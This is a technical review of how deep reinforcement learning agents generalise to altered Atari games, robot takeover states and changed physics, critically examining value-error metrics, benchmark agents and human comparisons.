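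Earlier evidence from human starts seemed more encouraging. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that Double DQN clearly outscored the original DQN from such starts across 49 games, and took this to suggest that "appropriate generalizations occur". Witty's agent used the same training target as Double DQN, yet it overestimated its future reward after human starts. The results are compatible because van Hasselt compared two agents from the same positions, while Witty compared one agent across positions. An agent can outscore its predecessor from human starts and still play much worse there than in its usual game.

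### Longer training, smaller networks and random openings

Witty and colleagues tried three remedies based on the usual ways to reduce overfitting in supervised learning: more data, a smaller model and more varied data.

Copies of the agent saved after 10, 20, 30 and 40 million actions were compared with the fully trained agent. Longer training raised TAR in the ordinary game but slightly lowered it on the altered boards. Since every episode starts in the same place, extra training mostly adds experience of the same game.

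Smaller networks did somewhat better. Halving the size of the fully connected layers, which turn visual features into Q-values, helped most across the altered conditions. Removing one of the three convolutional layers, which extract those features from the image, also helped, particularly when the enemies were changed.

The largest gain came from making the agent start each training episode with 50 random actions. This agent did better than the main one in every condition and collected almost twice as much reward after human starts and in all five interventions. With a shifted enemy, it came close to the benchmark agent trained on that alteration.

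Some of the improvement may come from familiarity, because an agent that begins every training episode with 50 random moves has practised recovering from 10 or 20 of them. But random opening moves cannot remove an enemy or add a segment to the board, so the gains in those tests are better evidence of generalisation. The gains also start from a low base. If the main agent earned 10 per cent of its normal reward on some altered board, doubling that would still leave a loss of 80 per cent.

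It isn't clear what these agents learned that the others did not. Witty and colleagues froze each agent's convolutional layers and retrained the rest for 25 million steps in a version where the enemies moved by a different rule. The agents trained with random openings did not consistently adapt better, as they should have if random openings had produced better visual features. In image recognition, features that transfer well to new tasks usually go with good generalisation, but that pattern didn't hold here.

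### Did value error rise as reward fell?

Witty and colleagues report that VEE and TAR are "very highly anti-correlated" across their experiments. They infer that an agent's ability to choose good actions is related to its ability to judge the value of a state. Their chart is weak evidence for this, because they divided each condition's VEE by its TAR, which inflates the plotted error as reward falls.

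The table uses invented numbers for three agents, whose reward drops from 100 to 10, to show how misleading this can be. The first agent always overestimates by 5, the second always predicts 45, and the third becomes more accurate as its reward falls.

| TAR | True value | VEE, constant error | Divided by TAR | VEE, constant prediction | Divided by TAR | VEE, shrinking error | Divided by TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
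| 100 | 40 | 5 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 25 | 5 | 0.10 | 20 | 0.40 | 3 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 8 | 5 | 0.50 | 37 | 3.70 | 1 | 0.10 |

The plotted error rises as TAR falls in all three cases, even for the third agent, whose predictions improved.

Other results rule out that last case for the comparison with the control. Dividing by a positive number can't change the sign of an error, so the shift from errors around 0 in the control to consistent overestimation elsewhere is real. Witty and colleagues also plotted the undivided predicted and actual values for individual episodes, and the gap was wider for the interventions. The agent therefore overestimated more once the game had changed. It remains uncertain whether, among the altered conditions, those with the lowest reward also had the largest errors, because the paper gives no correlation coefficient or table of undivided errors.

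Even undivided errors would be partly anticorrelated with reward by construction. If the prediction doesn't change, as with the constant-prediction agent, VEE rises by 1 each time the true value falls by 1. A strong anticorrelation would then mean that the agent didn't lower its predictions when it played worse. This matters, especially to anyone who relies on the predictions as a warning, but it is a narrower claim than a general link between choosing well and predicting well. Later work on Procgen found cases where agents generalised better but predicted value less accurately.

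Because future rewards are discounted, the relationship between TAR and VEE depends on when the agent fails. Suppose an agent earns rewards at an even rate and normally survives for 1,200 actions, with the standard discount factor of 0.99. If it dies after 600 actions, its TAR halves, but the value of its starting state drops by only about 0.2 per cent, so a prediction made at the start would still look accurate. If it dies after 50, the value drops by about 60 per cent. Filled segments and a moved player caused early failures like this, which show up in both metrics. An alteration that causes trouble only late in the game could greatly reduce TAR with hardly any effect on VEE at the start.

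A better test would report the average prediction and the average true value for each condition. It would then compare the absolute error with the share of attainable reward that the agent collected, which requires a good estimate of the attainable reward.

### How reliable were the benchmark agents?

The table gives the benchmark agent's TAR for each intervention as a percentage of the baseline. Intervenidar's enemies follow a timetable and don't react to the player, so an experimenter could check these figures separately by recording the main agent's moves in an ordinary game and replaying them on the altered board.

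| Intervention | Benchmark agent's TAR (% of baseline) | What a replay of the main agent's moves would earn |
|---|---|---|
| Segment added | 94 | Uncertain, since the player may turn off at the new junction |
| Player moved | 90 | Uncertain, since the moves start from the wrong place |
| Segments filled | 77 | The usual reward, minus at most four segments |
| Enemy shifted | 74 | Uncertain, since the player may run into the shifted enemy |
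| Enemies removed | 14 | The usual reward |

The benchmark agent's 14 per cent can't be close to what is attainable. Removing enemies leaves the player with fewer ways to die. The replayed moves would cover the same segments at the same times, and the remaining enemies would be where they always are. If the game works as Witty and colleagues describe it, with reward only for covering segments, at least 100 per cent is attainable. The benchmark agent's training must have gone badly, and an agent could play terribly, earning only 20 per cent of its usual reward with enemies missing, and still beat the benchmark.

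The benchmark for filled segments may also be too low. If the main agent normally covers 50 segments, a replay would cover at least 46, or 92 per cent. For an agent that normally covers only 20, a replay would still cover at least 80 per cent. If so, the main finding is stronger, because the agent that stood still on these boards lost even more, relative to what was possible, than the benchmark suggests.

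Such failures are hard to spot when only one agent is trained per condition. Tosch and colleagues trained ten copies of each of their agents from different random seeds, and one of the ten trained on Breakout with the ACKTR algorithm averaged less than 2 points in every trial. If that had been the only copy, it would have been useless as a benchmark. Training several agents per condition and using the best one as the benchmark would give a higher and safer lower bound.

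The off-policy tests should have included benchmark agents but did not. A person who has played for 900 steps has already covered part of the board, so an agent that takes over there has fewer segments left to collect on that level. Witty and colleagues divide its TAR by the reward from a whole ordinary game. Some of the apparent loss after late human starts and swaps may therefore reflect the smaller number of segments left. Comparing agents that start from the same positions avoids this problem. The gain from random openings comes from such a comparison, so it is more reliable than the size of the loss.

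### One game and one family of agents

Reward clipping makes TAR less informative here, because an agent that switched to less valuable targets on an altered board could still have the same TAR.

The training setup also made memorisation easy, because the agents saw only one board, one starting position and one schedule of enemy movements. The results are strong evidence that a DQN trained this way can master a game without learning much that applies to slight variants of it, but they don't show what it would learn from many different boards. Witty and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents with a suitable representation of the game did extrapolate, so the task is possible. They said nobody had yet shown the same for deep reinforcement learning from pixels.

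All the agents were DQNs. Witty and colleagues published the journal version in *Applied AI Letters* in November 2021. Its abstract adds that the analyses focus on DQNs, but the main conclusions there are the same as in the 2018 preprint's abstract. The journal version also adds Kaleigh Clary as an author. A shorter workshop paper by Witty, Lee and colleagues, *Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had already claimed the anticorrelation between VEE and TAR, using four agents for the swaps instead of five and no benchmark agents.

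Tosch and colleagues later extended the findings on reward to other algorithms. They rebuilt Amidar again as part of Toybox, a set of three adjustable Atari-like games. To check the copy, they trained thirty agents with three actor-critic algorithms and found similar scores and rankings in the copy and the original. They then tested one of the agents against enemies that followed different rules, including one that made them chase the player on sight. With the enemies starting close by and the jump button disabled, the agent died quickly under every rule except the timetable it had trained on. The researchers concluded that their agents had memorised the enemies' paths more than they had learned to avoid enemies. With jumping allowed, the same agent scored surprisingly well. The score alone would have suggested that it could cope with nearby enemies, but the researchers noticed that it was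 using up its jumps at the start of the game to get past them.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) also tests agents on altered versions of Amidar. When the player was a paint roller, a DQN's score fell from 867 to 71 and a PPO agent's from 1,052 to 271. Neither of these studies measured value error, so the only evidence on overestimation in altered versions of Amidar still comes from DQNs.

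## Taking over from another agent in mid-run (simulated robots)

Witty and colleagues' agent swaps in Amidar left open whether the agents played differently and how much reward was still available at the swap. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, addressed both questions with a much larger set of swaps on simulated robots. In their *relay evaluation*, a trained agent called the "stranger" controls the robot for a while, and then the agent under test takes over.

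### States from which a robot can stay upright

A fall after a takeover is weak evidence against the tested agent if the robot was already toppling, because perhaps no policy could have saved it. Lan and colleagues therefore test only *controllable* states. A state is controllable if it lies on a high-return run that continues for at least L more steps, where they set L to 500. A full run lasts 1,000 steps, so every takeover comes in the first half. The other agent's run shows that at least one policy can keep the robot going from that state, and the tested agent passes if it also lasts 500 steps.

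The stranger agent therefore serves as a benchmark agent, without extra training for each test condition. All of these states can occur in the ordinary environment, so they are what Witty and colleagues call off-policy rather than unreachable.

Without this selection, a failure rate is harder to interpret. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) train simulated robots alongside a recovery controller that takes over whenever a robot leaves a designated safe region. On the four-legged Ant, 8.7 per cent of these takeovers end in a fall. Some of those falls may have been unavoidable by the time the controller took over, so the figure doesn't measure the controller's skill alone.

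Lan and colleagues used four robots from the MuJoCo simulator: Humanoid, the two-legged Walker2d, the one-legged Hopper, and Ant. For each robot they trained ten agents with each of four algorithms, 160 agents in all. The algorithms were PPO, soft actor-critic (SAC), TD3 (another actor-critic method) and a version of PPO made robust to small disturbances in its observations. They ran each agent 200 times, kept the 100 runs with the highest returns and drew five states from each, so every agent supplied 500 test states for the others.

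### How often the agents fell

The table gives failure rates (%) for agents that took over from a stranger trained with the same algorithm. The "own states" columns show how often the strangers themselves fell when they continued from the same states.

| Robot | SAC, own states | SAC after takeover | PPO, own states | PPO after takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.92 | 38.0 | 3.9 | 81.6 |
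| Walker2d | 0.78 | 26.9 | 0.0 | 70.1 |
| Hopper | 0.37 | 32.6 | 0.85 | 56.5 |
| Ant | 0.63 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 3.5 |

Lan and colleagues describe the 3.9 per cent as PPO's failure rate in regular testing, but their results table defines it as the rate from the strangers' selected states. This strengthens the comparison, because both agents start from the same states. Even if every state behind the 3.9 per cent were unrecoverable, those states would explain only a small part of the 81.6 per cent.

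On Humanoid, Walker2d and Hopper, the strangers earned at least as much from the states where SAC fell as from those where it stayed up, so the states where SAC fell weren't harder for them.

Lan and colleagues observed that each agent held the robot's upper body in its own fixed posture. An agent that takes over has to shift the robot into its own posture without losing balance. When they plotted the states of six Humanoid agents in two dimensions, the clusters hardly overlapped, even for agents trained with the same algorithm. Such plots can exaggerate the gaps between clusters, so the failure rates are better evidence that the agents had learned different ways of running. Ant's low failure rate is probably due more to its four legs than to better learning.

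The rate also depends heavily on the choice of strangers, so two studies with different strangers could report very different rates for the same agent. The hardened PPO agents earned the most reward per step on Humanoid, and SAC fell in 83.8 per cent of takeovers from them. When the strangers were SAC agents with randomly chosen training settings, the rate was only 16.6 per cent. Lan and colleagues suggest that some of those strangers ran more slowly and so were easier to take over from.

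Differences between algorithms are less certain because SAC and TD3 agents trained for three million steps and PPO agents for one million. Agents trained with the same algorithm also varied widely. For example, the SAC figure of 38.0 on Humanoid has a standard deviation of 33.9.

### Failure rate beside mean reward

On Hopper, SAC fell in about a third of the runs after taking over from other SAC agents, but the mean reward would have hidden most of this problem. Its return averaged 1,777 over 500 steps, only 5 per cent below the 1,872 it earned when it stayed up. Most of the falls must therefore have come late, after the robot had collected much of its reward.

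On Humanoid, the mean return was about 2,000, but hardly any run had a return close to that. Lan and colleagues let fallen robots continue and counted a run as failed if its return stayed below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 500 to 1,500 increased SAC's failure rate only from 30.6 to 32.5 per cent, so very few runs had returns between the two.

The failure rate also has weaknesses. It depends on how long the evaluator waits. SAC fell in 21 per cent of Humanoid takeovers within 50 steps, 31 per cent within 100 and 38 per cent within 500. It also requires an agreed definition of failure. Lan and colleagues left out HalfCheetah, another standard robot, because the simulator lets it carry on after it has fallen over. An agent that stood still for 500 steps would not count as a failure, and the evaluator could detect the problem only from the reward.

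### Newer policies on unfamiliar trajectories

Lan and colleagues' SAC agents are tiny by current standards, with two layers of 256 units. Recent robot policies are far larger and take camera images and a written instruction as input, but they have similar trouble when a run begins with a different task. *DeRail* (2026) describes a test in which a robot arm follows one instruction for a fixed number of steps and then receives another. Ten tasks give 90 ordered pairs. Unlike with a controllable state, there is no proof that the new task is still possible from the state at the switch.

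*Causeway* (2026) provides some of that proof. On one group of tasks, a policy that had already committed to the first task never completed the second. Success rose to 57.5 per cent when the researchers steered the policy's internal representations, without retraining it, towards states from which it could do the new task. In their main tests, the success rate was 79.2 per cent when they placed the robot directly in a suitable state, so the policies could often do the second task, but not from the state in which the first had left them.

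A narrow range of training states is a likely cause. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) compares a policy adapted by reinforcement learning from a single demonstration with one that imitated 50 human demonstrations. The two succeeded about equally often under familiar conditions, but the adapted policy did worse after displacements of 5 or 10 centimetres. Training the original, more expressive network on 50 of the adapted policy's successful runs didn't close the gap, so network size was probably not the cause.

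Language models offer a looser parallel. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) interrupted 15 models' reasoning with a passage from an unrelated problem. On mathematics questions that every model normally solved, accuracy dropped to 74.9 per cent on average. The model with the best benchmark score recovered in only 33.4 per cent of cases, and a much smaller one in 98.4 per cent. The inserted passage was a distraction, though, whereas a stranger in a relay hands over a run that is going well. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) reports that partial reasoning from another model can help the model that continues it.

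### A rough reconstruction of value error

Lan and colleagues didn't compute VEE, but they published SAC's predicted Q-values. On Humanoid, when an SAC agent took over from other SAC agents, its average prediction was 103 in states where it went on to fall and 305 in states where it stayed upright. On the agent's own runs, the average was 590.

Comparing these predictions with the published returns requires discounting the returns. When SAC stayed upright on Humanoid, it earned 2,733 over 500 steps, or about 5.47 a step. If the reward is steady and the discount factor is 0.99, the discounted return is 5.47 × (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) / (1 − 0.99), or about 543, so the prediction of 305 is too low by about 238. The table applies the same calculation to three robots. Its "true" values and errors are estimates from this calculation, not figures from the paper.

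| Robot | States | Estimated true value | SAC's prediction | Estimated VEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | Own runs | 561 | 590 | +29 |
| Humanoid | After takeover, no fall | 543 | 305 | −238 |
| Walker2d | Own runs | 568 | 522 | −46 |
| Walker2d | After takeover, no fall | 563 | 394 | −169 |
| Hopper | Own runs | 364 | 363 | −1 |
| Hopper | After takeover, no fall | 372 | 355 | −17 |

The assumption of steady reward matters little. The agent earns about 2,825 in half an ordinary Humanoid run, only 92 more than it earns after a takeover. Even if it lost all 92 in its first few steps, the true value would still be about 470.

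The discount factor matters more. At 0.98, the true value would be only 273, so 305 would be an overestimate. But the predictions on the agents' own runs would then be about twice the true value on all three robots, while at 0.99 they nearly match it.

SAC's bonus for varied actions is harder to rule out. It can be positive or negative, and only the predictions include it. To explain the gap on Humanoid, the bonus would have to be far lower after a takeover than on the agent's own runs. The critic also learned the value of SAC's randomised training policy, whereas the test used the policy's best action. If random variation in its actions makes a fall more likely after a takeover, a lower prediction may be partly justified.

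With those reservations, SAC underestimates value here, unlike the agent in Amidar, which overestimated it. This is probably partly because SAC trains two critics and uses the lower of their predictions in its training targets. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* introduced this rule for actor-critic agents. It describes the underestimation that may result as acceptable, because the actor doesn't learn to seek out actions that the critic underrates. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, also describes underestimation as usually less dangerous than overestimation.

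The rule can't be the whole explanation, since SAC's predictions on its own runs are not consistently too low. Two critics trained on the same data may agree on familiar states but disagree on unfamiliar ones, where the lower prediction would be further from the truth. Adding critics could test this. *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics* (2020) notes that underestimation grows with the number of networks the minimum is taken over, so extra critics should also increase the error after takeovers.

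SAC also seems to have underestimated its discounted return in the Humanoid runs where it fell. Its average return in those runs was 319 before discounting, or about 58 steps at the usual rate. After discounting, that comes to roughly 240, or somewhat less if the falls came at very different times, but the predicted value was 103. The error was therefore larger in the runs that went well, the opposite of what Witty and colleagues reported.

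### Value predictions as a warning of failure

An operator might still treat low predictions as a warning, even if the predictions are too low everywhere. In Lan and colleagues' table, SAC's average prediction was lower in states where it fell than in states where it did not, for every robot and type of stranger. The difference was large on Humanoid but small on Hopper, where the averages were 337 and 355, with standard deviations of 47 and 29.

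If the predictions are normally distributed with the reported spreads, and we compare a random state where SAC stays up with a random state where it falls, the first has the higher prediction about 81 per cent of the time on Humanoid, 71 per cent on Walker2d and 63 per cent on Hopper. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

The 5 per cent difference between the Hopper critic's predictions may be correct. Hopper's failed runs earned 1,032 on average, which takes about 276 steps at the usual rate. With a discount factor of 0.99, a fall that far ahead lowers a state's value by only about 6 per cent. A network trained to predict the chance of falling within 500 steps would give better warning.

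Choosing a threshold is also difficult. On Humanoid, SAC's average prediction was 140 for the states it handled after taking over from hardened PPO agents, and 145 for the states where it fell after taking over from TD3 agents. A threshold that caught most of the falls after TD3 would therefore raise many false alarms after hardened PPO.

Other detectors look for unfamiliarity directly. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) uses a novelty detector that learns from a few successful runs and needs no examples of failure. This suits robots that learn by imitation, which usually have no critic. But an agent doesn't necessarily fail in an unfamiliar state. SAC stayed up in 62 per cent of its Humanoid takeovers from other SAC agents. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) instead learns how the environment normally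 moves from one state to the next, so it can detect both unfamiliar states and changed dynamics.

### Training from more starting points

Lan and colleagues also used low value predictions in a training method, Self-Trajectory Augmentation, which starts most episodes from promising states in the agent's own past runs. It draws five candidate states and picks the one with the lowest predicted value. When SAC agents took over from other SAC agents on Humanoid, the method cut their failure rate from 38.0 to 5.8 per cent, with no loss of reward in ordinary runs. Choosing the starting state at random cut it only to 19.7 per cent.

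They tuned one setting separately for each robot by comparing four options on the same strangers used in the final test, so these results may be somewhat too favourable. On Humanoid, the rate stayed below 10 per cent with all four options, but on Hopper it ranged from 9.8 to 23.6 per cent.

Starting from other agents' states also worked, but only with enough agents. States from 16 extra agents cut the Humanoid rate to 13.2 per cent, while states from a single extra agent raised it to 55.7 per cent, perhaps because the new agent overfitted to that agent's style. *PingpongDuo* (2026) applies a similar idea to humanoid robots that play table tennis. It trains footwork from the robot's postures after a stroke, and strokes from states reached during footwork.

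However, wider training can make value predictions worse. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, added random moves to the training data of a DQN that navigated four connected rooms. Its performance in new layouts improved slightly, but its predictions moved further from the optimal values. They then had the agent explore at the start of each training episode and play normally afterwards, much like the random openings in Amidar. This improved performance in new layouts further and kept the value error low. The researchers caution that the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of value error on generalisation.

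## Atari games made simpler, with human players as the reference

When an agent does worse after a change, the change may have made the task harder. Lan and colleagues guarded against this by testing only states from which another agent had kept the robot upright. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, make the task easier instead. If a game gets easier and the score still falls, they argue, difficulty can't be the cause. The Amidar board with one segment already filled in was a small example of this. The researchers extend the argument to many Atari games and have people play the same modified games for comparison.

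### Changing a game through its memory

As in Amidar, an agent can often succeed at an Atari game by memorising a sequence of moves. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, countered this with *sticky actions*, which make the game repeat the agent's previous action at random moments instead of taking the new one. This disrupts a memorised sequence but leaves the game unchanged. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, used the alternative modes and difficulty settings that the original programmers built into some games, and found that DQNs trained in one mode did poorly in others. However, researchers are limited to the existing modes and can't use them to change one element at will.

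*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) introduced a more precise tool. The games' source code isn't openly available, but the console keeps the state of the game in 128 bytes of memory. Anyone who knows what a byte holds can overwrite it while the game runs. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road, and bytes 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars. Setting them all to 0 turns every car black. Another group of bytes controls the cars' movement, so similar edits can make the cars drive side by side or stop.

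In Pong, the game stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two places, bytes 21 and 50. Only overwriting byte 21 works, because the game replaces byte 50 at the next step, much as Amidar returns a moved enemy to its scheduled position. To create a "lazy" opponent, HackAtari compares the ball's position at successive steps to tell which way it is moving. While the ball is heading for the agent, HackAtari holds the opponent's paddle where it last hit the ball. The opponent can move again once the agent has returned the shot.

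In their 2025 study, Delfosse and colleagues separate strict simplifications, such as the stopped cars, from changes that don't affect difficulty. Slightly shifting the shields in Space Invaders should be the second kind, since the player has as much cover as before. They report 30 variations in one place, but their full list has 32, across 17 games.

### The agents, the players and the scores

Six of the agents learned from screen images. Four of these were DQN and its descendants Munchausen DQN, i-DQN and C51. C51 predicts a range of possible returns with their probabilities instead of a single average. The other two were PPO and IMPALA, an actor-critic method designed for training on many copies of a game at once. Four more agents were object-centred and received simplified maps of where the objects were, or lists of properties such as position, instead of screen images. The researchers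 tested the agents over 30 episodes per game.

Atari scores run from single digits to many thousands, so the study puts them on a common scale:

human-normalised score = (agent's score − random play) / (expert human's score − random play)

An agent that plays at random scores 0 and one that matches the expert scores 1. *Performance change* is the percentage by which an agent's score rises or falls on the altered game, after subtracting the score of random play. A change of −100 per cent means the agent now does no better than random play. The researchers summarise results across games with the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results.

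The human group is larger than in most such studies. 160 people completed the study, and the analysis included 128 of them. The paper also gives an unexplained figure of 134, so 128 is the better one to quote. If each person played only one game, the 15 games in the main comparison still averaged fewer than nine players each.

### How far the scores fell

IMPALA's performance dropped the least among the six image-based agents, but it still lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games. On a poster for the 2025 study, Delfosse and colleagues reported drops on the human-normalised scale of 0.5 for IMPALA and 1.0 to 1.4 for the other five. The object-centred agents had smaller drops than most of the image-based agents, at 0.2 to 0.7, but they still didn't match the human players. Part of their advantage may come from the scale, because an agent that starts at 0.6 can lose only 0.6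 before it is playing at random, a third of what an agent that starts at 1.8 can lose.

Some scores rose. The poster includes an increase of 7,064 per cent, apparently IMPALA's on Asterix. In an ordinary average over 15 games, that result alone would add about 470 percentage points and turn a general decline into a large improvement. The interquartile mean prevents this, but it also hides that some agents benefited from some of the changes.

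### Easier for whom?

The 2024 experiments show why the simplification argument depends on what "easier" means. Delfosse and colleagues tested PPO agents trained on the original games on altered versions. As benchmarks, they also trained separate PPO agents directly on each altered game. The table gives the average scores. The "share kept" column is calculated from these scores and shows the original agent's margin over random play on the altered game as a percentage of the benchmark agent's margin.

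| Altered game | PPO, original game | Same PPO, altered game | Benchmark PPO, altered game | Share kept (%) | People, original game | People, altered game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, one arm only | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 14 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | – | 7,320 | 50,000 |
| Freeway, cars side by side | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 70 | 21.7 | 22.4 |
| Freeway, black cars | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 75 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
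| Frostbite, ice stays still | 313 | 265 | 991 | 22 | 4,916 | 29,360 |
| Kangaroo, no dangers | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | – | 2,344 | 12,200 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 15 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Pong, lazy opponent | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | 20 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Space Invaders, no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 36 | 640 | 726 |

PPO's apparent failures are most dramatic in Donkey Kong and Kangaroo, where its score drops to 0 on simplified versions that people find far easier. PPO agents trained on those versions from the start also score 0. Delfosse and colleagues explain that PPO had never reached the end of the level in the original games, so it had never received a reward for doing so. It had earned its points along the way, for instance by punching monkeys in Kangaroo, and the simplified version has no monkeys. The edits make the levels easier to finish but remove the rewards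 that an agent could find by trial and error, so the games become harder for PPO to learn. The paper's statement that agents consistently mastered the altered games doesn't hold for these two.

The zeros show that PPO never learned to finish the level. They are poor evidence that it failed to transfer that skill, because it lacked the skill in the original game too. Kangaroo is also among the 15 games in the 2025 comparison, where a version without monkeys would raise the same problem.

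A stricter definition would avoid this by counting a change as a simplification only if the agent's old moves, replayed in the altered game, would earn at least as much as before. Stopping the cars meets this definition, since every crossing that used to succeed still does. Removing the barrels from Donkey Kong does not, because jumping where a barrel used to be earns nothing.

The benchmark agents can also reveal a failure that is not apparent from the original score alone. On Frostbite with still ice, the benchmark agent tripled the original score, and PPO scored less than a quarter of what was attainable. PPO's score was only 15 per cent below the original, which on its own might suggest reasonable generalisation. The benchmark agents trained for only 10 million frames, with three copies per condition, so more training might raise the attainable score further.

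### What people bring to the comparison

Human scores are another check on difficulty. In the 2024 table, people improved on every altered game except Boxing, where their score fell to slightly below random play's −10.8. One-armed Boxing is therefore not a simplification, regardless of how it affects PPO's score. Some of the other human gains are too small to be strong evidence that the games became easier. Delfosse and colleagues averaged as few as three people per game, and the improvement on Pong, for example, was 1.5 points, with a standard deviation of 6.4 on the altered version.

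People also bring a lot of prior knowledge to a game. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018) tested how much this helps by altering a game so that players could no longer use various kinds of prior knowledge, such as the expectation that visually distinct objects matter. Their solving time rose from about 2 minutes to more than 20. Similarly, a person who sees stopped cars in Freeway already knows that a parked car won't run anyone over. The agents had only their experience of the original game, and the human results don't show that this is enough to handle the change without such ordinary knowledge.

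People also keep learning during a test, so someone who crosses the road badly on the first attempt can do better on the second. The agents' networks were fixed, so an agent's thirtieth episode did not benefit from the previous 29. Comparing the agents only with people's first episodes on the altered game would be fairer.

### Shortcut or unfamiliar screen?

In the 2025 study, Delfosse and colleagues conclude that the agents rely on shortcuts, rules that work in training only because two things happen to go together. In Pong, their clearest example, the opponent's paddle normally follows the ball, so an agent can tell roughly where the ball is from the paddle's height and return it by copying the opponent. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that influence a decision, don't reveal this because they mark both paddles and the ball, just as they would for an agent that tracked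 the ball itself.

The lazy opponent's paddle is no longer a reliable guide to where the ball is. The ball still flies towards the agent as before, so an agent that tracked the ball would still return it. In the 2024 tests, PPO went from winning by 16 points on average to losing by 12.6. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse and colleagues also cite earlier work in which agents could no longer catch the ball once the researchers hid the opponent. Both results are consistent with agents following the opponent's paddle rather than the ball.

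These results also fit a simpler explanation. The agent had never seen the opponent stand still while the ball approached, and a network may give poor outputs for any unfamiliar screen, whatever rule it learned. In Freeway, painting the cars black lowered PPO's score by 22 per cent, even though it did not change how they moved. Lining the cars up lowered the score by 35 per cent. Reliance on the usual traffic pattern could explain the difference between the two, but the unfamiliar look of the screen could explain much of the 35 per cent loss.

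*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much the same team, strengthens this doubt. The team rebuilt more than 45 Atari games from scratch so that researchers can edit the rules directly, for example to move the ladders in Kangaroo, whose positions aren't stored in the console's memory. They trained PPO on 15 of the rebuilt games and tested it on altered versions. Scores fell in most cases, and on several games changing only the objects' images was enough to lower them. They also remark that agents can't be moved directly from one simulator of a game to another, because small differences in implementation are enough to make them fail. If an agent can fail on a faithful copy of a game, its failure on a simplified version doesn't show that it relied on the element that the experimenter simplified.

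Three kinds of test could separate the explanations. The first is a control that changes an equal amount of the screen without altering anything relevant. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this in Breakout by recolouring either the bricks or the score display and the wall above, with a similar number of pixels changed. The second is to examine the agent's behaviour as well as its score. If a Pong agent copies its opponent, its paddle should stay level with the opponent's frozen paddle, whereas a merely confused agent has no reason to go there. The third is to test object-centred agents that receive positions as numbers. A new colour can't affect them, so if they also fail, the cause must be how the objects are arranged or behave.

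In *JAXtari*, Delfosse and colleagues accept part of this criticism, acknowledging that some alterations change the objective, the difficulty or the best policy, which makes comparisons ambiguous. They recommend separate reporting for visual changes, dynamics changes, reward changes and simplifications. In their rebuilt games, a PPO agent can train from images for 100 million steps in under an hour on a single graphics processor, so training five benchmark agents for each of 32 variations would take less than a week.

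### What value error could add

Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 study reports VEE, so their results don't show whether the agents lowered their predictions when their scores fell. An agent that had earned all its points in Kangaroo from monkeys might still predict a high return once the monkeys were gone, as the agent in Amidar did on altered boards, or it might predict a return near zero.

Lazy-opponent Pong would be a good first test, with ordinary Pong as the control. Each point changes the reward by 1, so reward clipping has no effect. PPO loses heavily against the lazy opponent, so if its critic kept predicting a positive return, its estimates would on average have the wrong sign as well as the wrong size.

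Most of the 2025 study's image-based agents predict values directly, and C51 predicts a distribution whose average is the value estimate. Munchausen DQN would need the same correction as soft actor-critic, because in training it adds a bonus to the reward based on the probability its policy gives the chosen action.

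## Control tasks with changed physics or changed goals

In a simulated control task, an experimenter can change a number, such as the weight of a robot, and so choose how far a test lies from the training conditions. The difference between ordinary Pong and Pong with a lazy opponent is hard to quantify. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) introduced a protocol that uses numerical changes to compare algorithms.

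### Default, random and extreme physics

The protocol uses six tasks. Four are classic control problems, such as Mountain Car and balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), and two are simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. Each task has two or three adjustable physical parameters and comes in three versions. Version D keeps every parameter at its default. Version R draws new values at the start of each episode from a range around the default, and version E draws them from the intervals on either side of that range. These are the settings for Hopper:

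| Parameter | D | R | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor power | 0.75 | 0.60–0.90 | 0.40–0.60 or 0.90–1.10 |
| Torso density | 1,000 | 750–1,250 | 500–750 or 1,250–1,500 |
| Joint friction | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 | 0.2–0.5 or 1.1–1.4 |

Packer and colleagues chose the ranges by hand so that an agent trained on D would struggle in R and fail in E. In E, all the parameters are extreme at once, so no test combines extreme power with ordinary friction. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* adds a mixed test, with one parameter inside the training range and one outside it.

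Every algorithm trains on each version and faces all three in testing, which gives nine pairs. If RE stands for the success rate of an agent trained on R and tested on E, the three summary scores are:

Default = DD

Interpolation = RR

Extrapolation = (DR × DE × RE)^(1/3)

The last is a geometric mean, so a single bad result lowers it sharply. Success rates of 60, 10 and 40 per cent give a score of 29, compared with an ordinary average of 37, and one rate of 0 makes the score 0.

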